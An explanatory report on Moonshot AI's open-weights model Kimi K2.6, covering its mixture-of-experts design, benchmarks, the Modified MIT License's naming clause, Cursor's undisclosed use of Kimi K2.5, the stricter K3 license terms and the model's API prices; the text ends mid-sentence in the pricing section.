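# Kimi K2.6: license, prices and launch-day availability

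## What did Moonshot release in April 2026, and how could people get it?

Kimi K2.6 is a large language model that Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released on 20 April 2026. It accepts text, images and video and writes text. Moonshot built it mainly for programming and for agents, which are programs in which a language model works through a long job on its own, using tools such as a search engine or a command line. The company also published the model's weights, the roughly one trillion numbers (also called parameters) that are learned in training and determine how the model turns an input into an output.

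K2.6 is no longer Moonshot's leading model. The company announced its current one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026 in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The K3.1 Pro weights followed in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

Both are open-weights models, which means anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, even if the developer doesn't publish the training data and code. Moonshot called K2.6 "open source", a term that implies more than downloadable weights. The education company DeepLearning.AI pointed out in *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs* that Moonshot disclosed neither the training data nor the methods that set K2.6 apart from its predecessor. People who download K2.6 can run and modify it but couldn't rebuild it from scratch.

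### Where K2.6 sits in the Kimi line

Moonshot started the line in July 2025 with K2, which already had a trillion parameters. K2 came with the custom license that K2.6 still uses, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Neither K2 nor its September 2025 update was a reasoning model, one that writes out its working before answering. The line's first reasoning model was K2 Thinking, released on 6 November 2025, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025).

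K2.5 followed on 27 January 2026. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Moonshot made it by training the K2 base model further on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed images and text, and let users choose between a thinking mode and a faster instant mode. K2.6 has the same architecture as K2.5, so any improvement between January and April came from training. Moonshot released K2.7 Code, a programming model built on K2.6, on 12 June. It reported that K2.7 Code used about 30% fewer reasoning tokens than K2.6, but users cannot switch the reasoning off.

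Moonshot announced K3, a much larger model with 2.8 trillion parameters and room for a million tokens of input, in mid-July 2026, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, and released the weights on 27 July. K3.1 Pro is the same size. It uses about 104 billion of its parameters for each token, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), compared with 32 billion for K2.6. K2.6 still matters to anyone choosing a model to host, partly because it uses fewer parameters per token. It is also the newest general-purpose Kimi with about one trillion parameters, and the K3 license is stricter.

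K2.6 was attractive in April because it was an open model that came close to the best closed ones on the tasks Moonshot had designed it for. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing real problems in software projects, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* launch post reported a score of 58.6%, against 57.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 53.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, K2.6 led narrowly when the models could use tools but trailed clearly without them, scoring 34.7% against 39.8% for GPT-5.4 and 44.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis ranked it first among open-weights models on its composite index at the time, behind the leading closed models.

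Moonshot also described long unattended runs. In one, K2.6 spent 13 hours reworking an eight-year-old open-source engine for matching financial trades, making over 1,000 tool calls and changing more than 4,000 lines of code. Runs like this use a lot of text, which customers pay for.

### Tokens, reasoning and the context window

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often pieces of words. Developers usually reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send text to a model on someone else's machines and get text back. The operator charges for both input and output tokens, usually at a higher rate for output.

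In thinking mode, K2.6 writes out its reasoning before the answer, and the customer pays for that reasoning at the output rate. One of Moonshot's own code samples uses the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. The answer takes a few tokens, but the reasoning before it could take many times more. Instant mode skips the reasoning. Another setting, which is off by default but which Moonshot recommends for coding agents, keeps earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model reads it again on later turns. To estimate what a job will cost, a buyer therefore needs to know how many tokens the model will use as well as the price per token.

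K2.6's context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once, is 262,144 tokens (256 × 1,024), which Moonshot rounds to "256K". An agent that collects web pages and program output for hours can exceed this limit. When that happened in its own tests on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, Moonshot discarded all but the latest round of tool results.

### A trillion parameters, 32 billion at a time

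K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that most of its parameters sit in small networks called experts, only some of which are used for each token. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* model card, a router selects eight of 384 experts for each token, and one more shared expert handles every token. The router makes a new selection for every token in each of the 60 layers that contain experts. SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi-K2.6 model with 1T parameters, attention optimizations* (2026) describes this less precisely, as eight experts per prompt.

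Nearly all of the model's trillion parameters are in its experts. According to the published dimensions, each expert consists of three 7,168-by-2,048 grids of numbers, or about 44 million parameters. With 384 experts in each of 60 layers, that comes to about 1.01 trillion. Each token uses only eight of these experts per layer, which account for 21 billion of the 32 billion active parameters. The rest are in parts that every token passes through, such as the shared experts and the attention mechanism, which relates each token to the ones before it.

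Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, so K2.6 needs about 64 billion operations per token, while a model that used all trillion parameters would need about 2 trillion. This is why the number of active parameters largely determines the cost of serving the model. The cost of memory, however, depends on the full trillion, because any expert may be needed for the next token and the operator has to keep all of them loaded.

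Moonshot reduced the space the model takes up by storing most of the weights in INT4, a format that gives each weight four bits and so only sixteen possible values. At the more usual 16 bits, a trillion weights would fill about 2 terabytes. Moonshot keeps the attention mechanism, the shared experts and some smaller parts at higher precision. The other experts take up around 570 gigabytes in INT4, including one scaling factor for each group of 32 weights. The total is roughly 594 gigabytes, the size Artificial Analysis gave for K2 Thinking, which stores its weights the same way. The part of K2.6 that processes images adds less than 1 gigabyte. K3, by comparison, is a 1.56-terabyte download.

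Rounding weights this coarsely usually makes a model worse, especially a reasoning model, because its outputs are so long. In *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, Moonshot AI said it addressed this by applying the rounding during the last phase of training, so that the model learned to work with rounded weights. It reported roughly double the generation speed, and it used the same method for K2.6. Moonshot also ran all its published K2 Thinking benchmarks in INT4, so the scores apply to the compressed weights that people download.

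### Four ways to use it

On launch day, users could download the weights, call Moonshot's API, use Moonshot's own apps, or buy access from another company that ran the model on its own servers. The model was nominally the same in each case, but who ran it, what it cost and which contract applied differed.

| Route | Who runs the machines | Whom the user pays | Which terms bind the user |
|---|---|---|---|
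| Downloaded weights | The user, on owned or rented hardware | Nobody for the model; the user bears the hardware and power costs | The Modified MIT License |
| Moonshot's API | Moonshot | Moonshot, per token | Moonshot's API terms |
| Kimi website and app, Kimi Code | Moonshot | Moonshot, by subscription; basic use is free | Moonshot's terms for those products |
| Outside host | The host | The host, usually per token | The host's terms; the host itself must comply with the Modified MIT License |

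Downloading the model gives users the most control. The weights are on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Moonshot recommends three free programs for running them: vLLM, SGLang and KTransformers. The license lets people use the model commercially without paying Moonshot, though very large products must display its name. Moonshot also can't withdraw a downloaded copy, as it can an API. SemiAnalysis found that Moonshot closed its K2.5 API to newly registered customers after the K3 launch. K2.6 stayed on the price list, and anyone who already had the K2.5 weights could keep using them.

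The download doesn't include any of the software Moonshot has built around the model. Kimi Code, its programming assistant, and the Kimi app supply the tools and other software that an agent needs. Moonshot's "agent swarm" feature, for instance, splits a job among as many as 300 copies of the model working in parallel. A company that takes only the weights has to build its own equivalent.

At launch, Moonshot charged $0.95 per million input tokens and $4.00 per million output tokens to use K2.6 through its official API. The API accepted requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so developers could switch existing programs to K2.6 with small changes. Video input was still experimental and worked only through the official API.

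Outside hosts could offer K2.6 quickly because it had the same architecture as K2.5, and Moonshot told them they could reuse their existing setup. *Moonshot AI Kimi K2.6 now available on Workers AI* (2026), a notice from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, has the same date as Moonshot's release.

### What Moonshot stood to gain

Moonshot collects money on two of these four routes, and outside hosts compete directly with one of them. Giving the weights away therefore looks odd at first, especially for a company growing this fast. Its annual recurring revenue (current subscription and usage income scaled up to a full year) passed $100 million after the K2.5 release, according to CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6*. Its latest valuation was $18 billion, and its last two funding rounds together raised more than $1.2 billion.

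By mid-June, Moonshot's recurring revenue had passed $300 million and API sales made up more than 70% of all revenue, 李 (2026) reported in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, in *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%*. A person at an institution close to the company said Moonshot had disclosed the revenue figure while raising money at a $31.5 billion valuation, so it warrants the same caution as any number in a sales pitch. China Daily noted that Bloomberg put the valuation at about $50 billion in October, with a Hong Kong listing planned for early 2027.

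So open weights had not stopped Moonshot from selling access to its models, at least over those months. They may even have helped, since a developer can try a model anywhere and still end up buying from the company that made it. But three days after unveiling K3 in July, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. The K3 weights were not yet out, so no other company could host the model for those customers. K2.6's weights were available from the first day, so customers Moonshot could not serve could use another provider.

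## What does the Modified MIT License allow, and what does it require?

Moonshot released K2.6 under a Modified MIT License, which is the standard MIT License with one added paragraph. The standard license lets people do almost anything with a program. The added paragraph requires a commercial product or service that uses the model to display the model's name prominently, but only if it earns over $20 million a month or has over 100 million active users a month.

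### The license clause by clause

Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), the version that came with K2, gives anyone who obtains a copy of the model permission, free of charge, to use, change, publish and sell it, and to sublicense it (pass these permissions on to others). This covers running the model on one's own servers, fine-tuning it (training it further on one's own data), charging others for access, and selling an altered version under a new name. Unlike some other model licenses, the license has no list of forbidden uses. It also doesn't mention the model's outputs, so Moonshot claims no rights in what K2.6 writes for people who run it themselves.

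The MIT License is older than downloadable AI models, and its permission covers "this software and associated documentation files". K2.6's trillion weights aren't obviously either of those. Moonshot AI removed most of the doubt by stating in the model card that both the code and the weights are under the Modified MIT License.

The license's second paragraph, the notice condition, requires every copy, or substantial portion of one, to include the copyright line and the license text. A company that posts a fine-tuned K2.6 for others to download must therefore include both. The condition doesn't apply to a company that only lets customers send prompts to its servers, because that company isn't handing out copies.

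Moonshot must meet the same condition, because K2.6 contains two files of code from DeepSeek V3, an earlier model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. LittleDesignSolution's *THIRD PARTY NOTICES*, a file in a re-uploaded copy of K2.6, reproduces DeepSeek's copyright line and its MIT License in full. Anyone who redistributes the whole package should keep both companies' notices.

The third paragraph, in capital letters, is a disclaimer. Moonshot provides the model "as is" and accepts no liability for damages. It doesn't promise that the model works, suits any purpose or avoids infringing anyone's rights. The infringement point matters more than it would for most software, because Moonshot hasn't disclosed what it trained K2.6 on. If a publisher sued a company over text that K2.6 had reproduced, the company would have no claim against Moonshot under the license. Some sellers of closed models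 promise to cover business customers against such lawsuits.

Moonshot's own addition, at the end of the license, applies when the software or any derivative work is used for a commercial product or service above either limit. The product or service must then show the model's name on its user interface. Moonshot doesn't require companies to pay a fee, register or report their figures. The license has no penalty, grace period or termination clause for a company that leaves the name off.

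### Which name must the product show?

The K2 license requires the words "Kimi K2". A copy of the same clause from the K2.5 license, posted on the discussion site Hacker News, has "Kimi K2.5" instead but is otherwise identical.

For K2.6, the required name is apparently "Kimi K2.6". The evidence is secondhand, from The Machine Herald's *Moonshot AI Open-Sources Kimi K2.6* (2026), a machine-written article that relies on a report by the technology news site The Decoder for this detail. The name fits what Moonshot did with K2.5. A company above the limits should still follow the LICENSE file in the copy it downloaded, and it will probably have to change its label if it moves from K2.5 to K2.6.

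### Three invented cases

| Case | Product's monthly revenue | Product's monthly active users | Must it show the name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up whose only product runs on K2.6 | $5 million | 400,000 | No |
| A business program that runs on K2.6 | $25 million | 3 million | Yes |
| A small product that runs on a fine-tuned K2.6, at a company with total revenue of $2 billion a month | $3 million | 1 million | No |

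The revenue limit is equivalent to $240 million a year, and the start-up is at a quarter of it. It could still have to display the name because of how many users it has, since passing either limit is enough. A mostly free app with just over 100 million monthly users would have to show the name even if it earned only $5 million a month, or about five cents per user.

The business program's revenue is $5 million over the limit, so it doesn't matter that it has only 3 million users. The clause refers to the product's revenue, not the part that comes from K2.6, so all $25 million would count even if the program did bookkeeping and used K2.6 only to summarize invoices.

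In the third case the company is enormous, but it doesn't have to show the name because the product is small. The limits apply to "any of your commercial products or services", which means each product counts separately, and the license doesn't mention the total revenue of the company or its affiliates. Willison's description of the clause as requiring attribution "beyond a certain size of commercial entity" therefore isn't quite right. If this product grew to $21 million a month, the company would have to show the name. Fine-tuning wouldn't exempt it, because a fine-tuned K2.6 is Moonshot's weights with adjustments, which is about as clear a derivative work as a model can be.

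The license counts by product but doesn't define "product", so a company could also try to avoid the rule by splitting the $25 million program into two that earn $12.5 million each.

### What the wording leaves open

The clause drew questions within days of K2's release. On 14 July 2025 Stefano Maffulli, then head of the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the best-known definition of open source, posted it to the Initiative's license mailing list. The title of his post, *A new kind of badgeware license?* (2025), uses an old nickname for licenses that make users display the original developer's name or logo. He was writing in a personal capacity and didn't ask for a formal review, so the replies are the opinions of people who know software licenses well, not a ruling. They discussed the K2 text, but the K2.5 clause is identical except for the model name, and nothing suggests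 that Moonshot rewrote it for K2.6.

**Prominence.** The license gives no size, position or sample wording. Richard Fontana, of the software company Red Hat, didn't know whether a line explaining that the product had used Kimi K2 would be enough, or whether the company had to display "Kimi K2" like one of its own brands. A line on the main screen seems a sensible way to comply, and a mention buried in a legal page seems risky, but Moonshot could have settled this with one example. Josh Berkus thought the clause was unwise for Moonshot too, because it could weaken the company's control over the Kimi trademark. Buyers are supposed to be able to tell from a trademark who is responsible for a product, but the clause requires other companies to put the Kimi name on products Moonshot has never inspected.

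A company might sell a product with no interface, such as a code library or an API that only other programs call. Rob Landley asked what would happen if a company turned a product with an interface into a library without one, and whether it would matter if a separate program with an interface then used that library. The clause does not settle either question.

The license doesn't make clear whether its interface rule covers internal use. Suppose a company's engineers use K2.6 privately to help write a program that earns $25 million a month, but the finished program doesn't contain or call the model. On a broad reading, the company has "used" K2.6 "for" that product, because any help with making it counts. On a narrow reading, the product itself has to run on the model. Fontana found the phrase confusing and doubted that it was idiomatic English. The narrow reading better fits a rule about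 interfaces, which would naturally be meant to tell people which model they are using. But the K2 text has no exemption for internal use, whereas the later K3 license does, according to a Hacker News comment that quotes it.

**Models trained on K2.6's outputs.** Developers often have a strong model write thousands of examples and then train a smaller model on them, a method called distillation. The smaller model contains none of K2.6's weights, so it is much harder to call it a derivative work than a fine-tuned copy. Even if it isn't one, Moonshot could argue that a company running a large product on the smaller model used K2.6 for that product, because K2.6 helped to make the model. Moming Duan raised a milder case, in which someone uses Kimi only to clean a dataset and then trains their own model on it. Duan also asked what "derivative works" covers in this license, which doesn't define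 the term. That question rarely comes up with the plain MIT License because its conditions are so light.

A company that calls K2.6 on another firm's servers may have no direct duty to Moonshot, however large its product is, unless the host's contract passes the duty on. The license grants permission to a person who obtains a copy, which this company never does, and the added clause refers to "your" products. The host does have a copy, but it's unclear whose users it should count. If 50 customers each run an app with 3 million users, the host serves 150 million people indirectly but may have only 50 paying accounts. Duan also noted that sublicensing makes "monthly active users" hard to calculate.

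Revenue is also hard to measure when a company sells several programs together. For example, a suite of six programs, only one of which uses K2.6, might have a million subscribers who each pay $30 a month. The suite's monthly revenue of $30 million is over the limit, but an even split puts each program under it at $5 million. The license doesn't specify which figure to use, or whether one unusually good month is enough to trigger the duty.

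Most users are far below both limits, so none of this affects them. A company close to either one can ask Moonshot for written confirmation or show the name.

### Is it open source?

Moonshot calls K2.6 open source. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* files the K2 text under "Permissive", a category for licenses with few conditions, as distinct from "copyleft" licenses, which make people share their changes on the same terms. The category doesn't establish that the license meets the Open Source Definition. Artificial Analysis lists commercial use as allowed with restrictions.

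The Open Source Definition lists ten criteria for software licenses, and three of them are relevant to Moonshot's clause. The fifth prohibits discrimination against persons or groups, and the sixth prohibits it against fields of endeavor, such as business. The tenth requires a license to be technology-neutral, so its terms can't depend on a particular technology or style of interface.

Kevin P. Fleming argued on the mailing list that the clause breaks the sixth criterion, the tenth or both, because nobody can comply without a user interface. Fleming suggested applying the duty only to products that have one. Fontana's intuition was also that the clause doesn't conform. But Fontana was unsure about a revised version that still singled out large, powerful companies, since open-source licenses can treat some users differently. For example, the GNU General Public License, version 2, gives noncommercial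 distributors an extra way to meet its duty to provide source code.

Moonshot has a decent case. The clause doesn't stop anyone from using, changing or selling the model, and it requires only a credit from the biggest products. In 2007 the Open Source Initiative approved the Common Public Attribution License, which also requires people to display the original developer's name on an interface. However, Moonshot's clause applies only above a certain size, while that license applies to everyone.

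As written, the clause probably fails the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. The interface problem is the clearest reason, and Moonshot could fix it with a few words. It is less clear whether the size limits also count as discrimination. *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”* (Willison, 2026) lists Moonshot's license among those that don't match the definition. This can matter even to a small company, because some employers automatically approve standard open-source licenses and send everything else to a lawyer.

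K2.6 falls much further short of the Initiative's separate Open Source AI Definition, published in 2024, and would not meet it even without the naming clause. To meet that definition, developers must release the trained parameters, the code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Moonshot has not released its training data, and NVIDIA's page for K2.6 lists the size of the text portion as "Undisclosed". According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* entry, Moonshot published that model's weights, but its GitHub repository contains no training code.

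Some developers think this standard is too strict. People who want to adapt a model usually fine-tune the weights, which K2.6's license allows, and very few could afford to repeat the original training even with all the data. That is a fair argument that open weights are useful, but the data also lets outsiders check what went into a model, which K2.6's users can't do.

### DeepSeek V4's plain MIT License

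DeepSeek released V4, one of K2.6's main open-weights competitors, under the standard MIT License, so its terms are nearly identical to Moonshot's. Except for its last paragraph, Moonshot's license matches almost word for word the MIT text that DeepSeek used for its V3 code, which Moonshot reproduces in K2.6's third-party notices.

With V4, none of the three hypothetical products would have to display anything. The $25 million program could switch from K2.6 to V4 and remove the label the same day. Its owner would have to include DeepSeek's notice only when distributing copies of the model, and wouldn't have to interpret "used for" or track monthly revenue.

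Moonshot built K2.6 partly with DeepSeek's code, under the lighter terms of the MIT License, and met its obligation with a text file that few Kimi users will open. It requires considerably more from a large product built on K2.6. The MIT License allows this because it lets people set stricter terms for the work they add.

The difference between the two licenses is small for a start-up and fairly small for a large company that doesn't mind crediting Moonshot. It is bigger for a company that would rather not reveal which model it uses. Cursor, which makes programming software, ran into this issue with K2.5.

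### Extra terms from NVIDIA and other suppliers

The same weights can come with more conditions depending on where a company gets them. NVIDIA added K2.6 to its catalog on 29 April 2026, nine days after Moonshot released it, and offers it as a hosted trial and as a download.

For NVIDIA's hosted trial, the NVIDIA API Trial Terms of Service govern the service, and the NVIDIA Open Model Agreement governs use of the model. NVIDIA also lists Moonshot's Modified MIT License under "Additional Information". NVIDIA describes K2.6 as ready for commercial use, but that description is about the model and doesn't mean the trial terms let a company run a business on the free service.

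NVIDIA's catalog lists the "NVIDIA Open Model License Agreement" for the download, again with Moonshot's license as additional information. This title differs slightly from the one on the trial page, so a company's lawyers should read the agreement linked from the page they are using.

NVIDIA's terms don't replace Moonshot's. NVIDIA acknowledges that it neither developed nor owns K2.6. A company that distributes someone else's work can add its own conditions but generally can't cancel the owner's. A product that earns $25 million a month would have to show the model's name even if its maker downloaded K2.6 from NVIDIA. NVIDIA doesn't specify in its catalog which document prevails if the two conflict.

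Other suppliers can add restrictions that Moonshot's license doesn't have. The data company Databricks forbids customers to use the Kimi models it offers, or their outputs, to build or improve competing products or AI models. It also forbids them to remove attribution. Moonshot's license doesn't ban competing models, so a developer who wants to train a rival on K2.6's outputs would be better off downloading the weights from Moonshot's Hugging Face page, where neither NVIDIA's terms nor Databricks's apply.

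## Has the naming rule been enforced, and how did Moonshot's terms change afterwards?

There is no public record of Moonshot suing anyone over the naming rule or of a court interpreting it. The closest thing to a test came in March 2026, a month before K2.6, when Cursor, a popular program for writing code with AI, launched a model based on K2.5 without mentioning Kimi. Publicity and a private contract settled the matter within days. Four months later, Moonshot released K3 under a new license that keeps the naming rule and adds a much more demanding one for companies that sell access to the model.

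### Cursor's Composer 2

Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 and advertised its "frontier-level coding intelligence". Anysphere didn't name a base model, the existing model that a developer trains further.

A developer who posts as Fynn worked out within hours that Cursor's new model was based on Kimi K2.5, according to VentureBeat. Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that can record what an application sends and receives over the internet. One request contained the identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The first part plainly refers to Kimi K2.5, and "rl" is the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception with its previous model and soon blocked it again, but Fynn's post was already spreading and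 went on to reach 2.6 million views.

Several Moonshot employees posted that Cursor had not asked them for a license. *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*, by deepakness, reports that the posts soon disappeared. The K2.5 license could at most require Cursor to display a label, so other people were wrong to claim that Moonshot's terms banned all commercial use.

Cursor quickly confirmed the connection, and co-founder Aman Sanger said it was a mistake not to name the Kimi base from the start. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report of the same admission. On 20 March, Moonshot's Kimi account congratulated Cursor in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. Moonshot wrote that it was proud K2.5 had provided the foundation, and that Cursor was using the model through Fireworks AI, which hosts models for others, "as part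 of an authorized commercial partnership". The post didn't mention the naming rule.

### Why the rule seemed to apply

Cursor's reported annual revenue was above $2 billion, or about $167 million a month, more than eight times the license's revenue limit. Digital Applied (2026) gives a lower figure of over $1 billion, which is still at least $83 million a month.

Composer 2 was also clearly a derivative of K2.5. Later in March, Cursor's research team explained in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) that it had chosen K2.5 after comparing candidates on coding knowledge and other measures, then continued training K2.5's weights. Composer 2 has the same dimensions as K2.5.

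Going through Fireworks would probably not have exempted Cursor. The public license may not bind a company that only sends prompts to a host, but Cursor also trained the model. During reinforcement learning, Fireworks ran the model on practice tasks, while Cursor's training system updated the full set of weights and sent the changes to Fireworks after every step. Cursor must have had a copy of the weights to do this. Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* describes the same division of labor, in which Fireworks saved Cursor from building its own system for running the model at that scale.

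Without some other agreement, then, Cursor probably had to show "Kimi K2.5" on its interface.

### How a private contract can replace the public license

A copyright owner can offer the same work to different people on different terms. Moonshot's public license is an offer to everyone, and it doesn't stop Moonshot from letting one company leave the name off, for a fee or for free. Software companies have long done this. The makers of the MySQL database, for example, gave it away under a strict open-source license and sold a commercial license to customers who didn't want to follow the open-source terms.

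Moonshot's post implies that an agreement of this kind covered Cursor, but neither company has published one. The post doesn't make clear whether Cursor signed an agreement itself or relied on one between Moonshot and Fireworks. It also gives no date, so outsiders can't tell whether Cursor was covered on launch day. Some people speculated that Cursor had paid Moonshot after the story spread, but there is no evidence for that. The deleted posts suggest that some Moonshot employees didn't know about any agreement, which could easily happen if Fireworks had handled it. VentureBeat concluded only that Cursor may not have been meeting the attribution requirements at first, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

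Cursor has named Kimi since then. Its researcher Rush thanked the teams behind K2.5 and Fireworks in *A technical report on Composer 2*. When Cursor announced Composer 2.5 in May, it described the model as "built on the same open-source checkpoint as Composer 2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5". If the public license did apply, these credits weren't enough, because they appeared in blog posts and the clause requires the name on the product's interface. Moonshot hasn't publicly asked for more.

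A company that wants to use K2.6 in a large product can't safely conclude from the Cursor case that Moonshot ignores missing labels. Moonshot said Cursor had an agreement, and most companies won't have one. Moonshot can't cite the case as a precedent for enforcing the rule either.

### How much of Composer 2 was Cursor's own work?

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi K2.5 base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Cursor trained K2.5 further on a large body of data, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks that imitated real Cursor sessions.

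By Cursor's figures, the training made a real difference. K2.5 scored 36.0 on CursorBench, a test drawn from Cursor's engineering work, and Composer 2 scored 61.3. A large gain there isn't surprising, because Cursor wrote the test and ran it in the same software it had used for training. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual, which uses software problems in several programming languages, is less certain. Cursor measured 65.1 for K2.5 and 73.7 for Composer 2, but Moonshot had reported 73.0 for K2.5 using its own setup.

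The naming rule covers derivative works however much their makers add, so Cursor's contribution to Composer 2 doesn't affect whether the rule applies, though it does answer the charge that the model was just Kimi under another name. Critics also thought Cursor should have told its customers about Kimi whatever the license required. VentureBeat argued that businesses need to know what their suppliers' products are built on to judge security, compliance and supply-chain risks. It also pointed to a motive for keeping quiet, since investors valued Cursor at $29.3 billion as an AI research company and some customers are wary of Chinese models.

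The critics have the stronger argument, and later events support them. In November 2026, two US House committees reported that Anysphere planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weights models because of geopolitical risk (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*). SpaceX had completed its purchase of Cursor in August. A customer with the same worry in March could not have acted on it without knowing that Composer 2 came from Kimi.

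### What changed with Kimi K3

Moonshot released the K3 weights on 27 July 2026 under the "Kimi K3 License", which no longer has MIT in its name. Willison credited Moonshot with consistently calling K3 "open weight" and not describing its license as open source.

Much of the text still follows the MIT License, but Moonshot AI now explicitly lists the weights and parameters among the things the license covers. The display rule has the same two limits as before, and the required name is "Kimi K3".

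The new rule applies to "Model as a Service", which the license defines as letting others run or fine-tune a language model with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. Selling K3 through an API is the obvious example. The definition excludes finished products that use the model only within particular features, and services that only pass requests to another company's servers.

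| Rule | Who is covered | What is measured | What is owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2.6 display rule | Anyone using the model, or a derivative of it, for a commercial product or service | That product's monthly users (over 100 million) or monthly revenue (over $20 million) | The model's name, shown prominently on the interface |
| K3 display rule | The same, except for internal use and access through Moonshot's products or certified partners | The same two limits | "Kimi K3", shown prominently on the interface |
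| K2.6 hosting rule | None | Nothing | No separate agreement |
| K3 hosting rule | Companies that run a Model as a Service business, or have an affiliate that does, with the same exceptions | Combined revenue of the company and its affiliates over any 12 consecutive months (over $20 million) | A separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use |

The display rule's $20 million limit counts one product's revenue in a month, while the hosting rule's $20 million limit counts a whole corporate group's revenue over a year. On an annual basis, the hosting limit is therefore one-twelfth as high. A small host that earns $3 million a year from running models would exceed it if a sister company earned $18 million selling office furniture. The host would then need an agreement before selling access to K3. It could sell access to K2.6 without an agreement, and at that size it wouldn't have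 to display the name.

The hosting rule can also affect products unrelated to hosting, because a company above the limit needs an agreement before using K3 for "any commercial purpose". For example, a large cloud company would need an agreement to put K3 inside an accounting program if another part of its business sells model access.

Both K3 rules exempt internal use, which K2.6's license doesn't mention. DoorDash's chief technology officer said in July that the delivery company gives "lower-level work" to K2.6, according to Fortune (2026). The K3 terms would clearly exempt that work if it never reaches anyone outside DoorDash. The exemption may not cover a company whose engineers use the model to write software for sale, because internal use must not make the model's outputs available to third parties, and the code in a finished program could well count as output.

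The other exemption covers anyone who uses K3 through Moonshot's official products or "certified inference partners". This resembles the route Moonshot described for Cursor. A company with Cursor's revenue could now build a product on K3 through a certified host without displaying the name. It is less clear whether the exemption would cover a company that also trained its own copy of the weights, as Cursor did.

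### Who gains and who loses

Moonshot stands to gain most, because it can now ask for a share of what other companies earn from its model. In August it was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, seeking up to 30% of their K3 revenue, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), which cites Reuters. Some smaller cloud companies had already signed similar deals, according to Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*. The license sets no percentage, so a host that passes $20 million is required only to negotiate.

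Hosts lose under K3's terms, and their customers may too, because a host that gave up 30% of its revenue would have to charge about 43% more to keep the same amount per token. Most of the seven hosts offering K3 on the marketplace OpenRouter at launch charged the same as Moonshot. Wallstreetcn found this odd, since hosts have different costs and could set their own prices, but it had no evidence that Moonshot had fixed the prices. Hosts below the revenue limit have an advantage because they owe Moonshot nothing, although few companies that small could afford the hardware for a model of K3's size. The blog Interconnected called the limit "comically low" and expected almost every company that resells models to exceed it.

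Companies that run K3 only for their own staff lose nothing under the license.

American hosts also face a legal risk that they didn't have with K2.6. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official cited by Interconnected, has argued that courts might not let the US government ban the use of freely downloaded weights, because a download could count as an exempt transfer of information. A contract with Moonshot is much easier to prohibit. The Commerce Department could try to block it as a transaction with a "foreign adversary", and sanctions on Moonshot would make it illegal. The US Treasury Secretary has suggested blacklisting the company, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3*.

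Moonshot does not appear to have explained the change publicly, and the license gives only an email address for questions. Interconnected's explanation is plausible. Large models are expensive to train, Moonshot is preparing to list its shares, and it has too little computing capacity to serve everyone itself. Letting others host the model for a share of their revenue would help with all three. The Cursor episode may also have encouraged Moonshot to write certified partners into the license.

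### Does the new license affect K2.6?

The K3 license doesn't affect K2.6. It applies to "this software", meaning K3, and doesn't mention earlier models. K2.6's license has no expiry date and no clause that lets Moonshot change the terms later. Like the standard MIT License, it doesn't contain the word "irrevocable", so lawyers could argue over whether Moonshot can withdraw it, but Moonshot has shown no sign of trying. Even if Moonshot put new terms on future downloads of K2.6, people who already had the model could rely on the license that came with their copy.

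A host that doesn't want to share revenue with Moonshot can therefore keep selling access to K2.6. Hosts need to check the license for each newer model. Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists a separate license label, "kimi-k3.1-pro", for the company's current flagship, so an agreement for K3 may not cover it.

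## What did Moonshot charge for K2.6?

Customers could pay Moonshot to run K2.6 either by the token, through the API, or by the month, through a subscription that covered the Kimi app and Kimi Code. The API cost $0.95 per million tokens of new input, $0.16 per million of cached input and $4.00 per million of output. The cheapest subscription with Kimi Code cost $19 a month.

Those prices haven't changed since April, but Moonshot stopped offering K2.6 to newly registered API customers on 31 October 2026.

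### The API prices

The prices come from Kimi, the brand under which Moonshot runs its apps and developer platform, and they exclude tax. Cached input is text that Moonshot's servers processed recently and can reuse. New input is everything else in a request. Output includes the reasoning that K2.6 writes in thinking mode. With token counts in millions, the cost of a job in dollars is:

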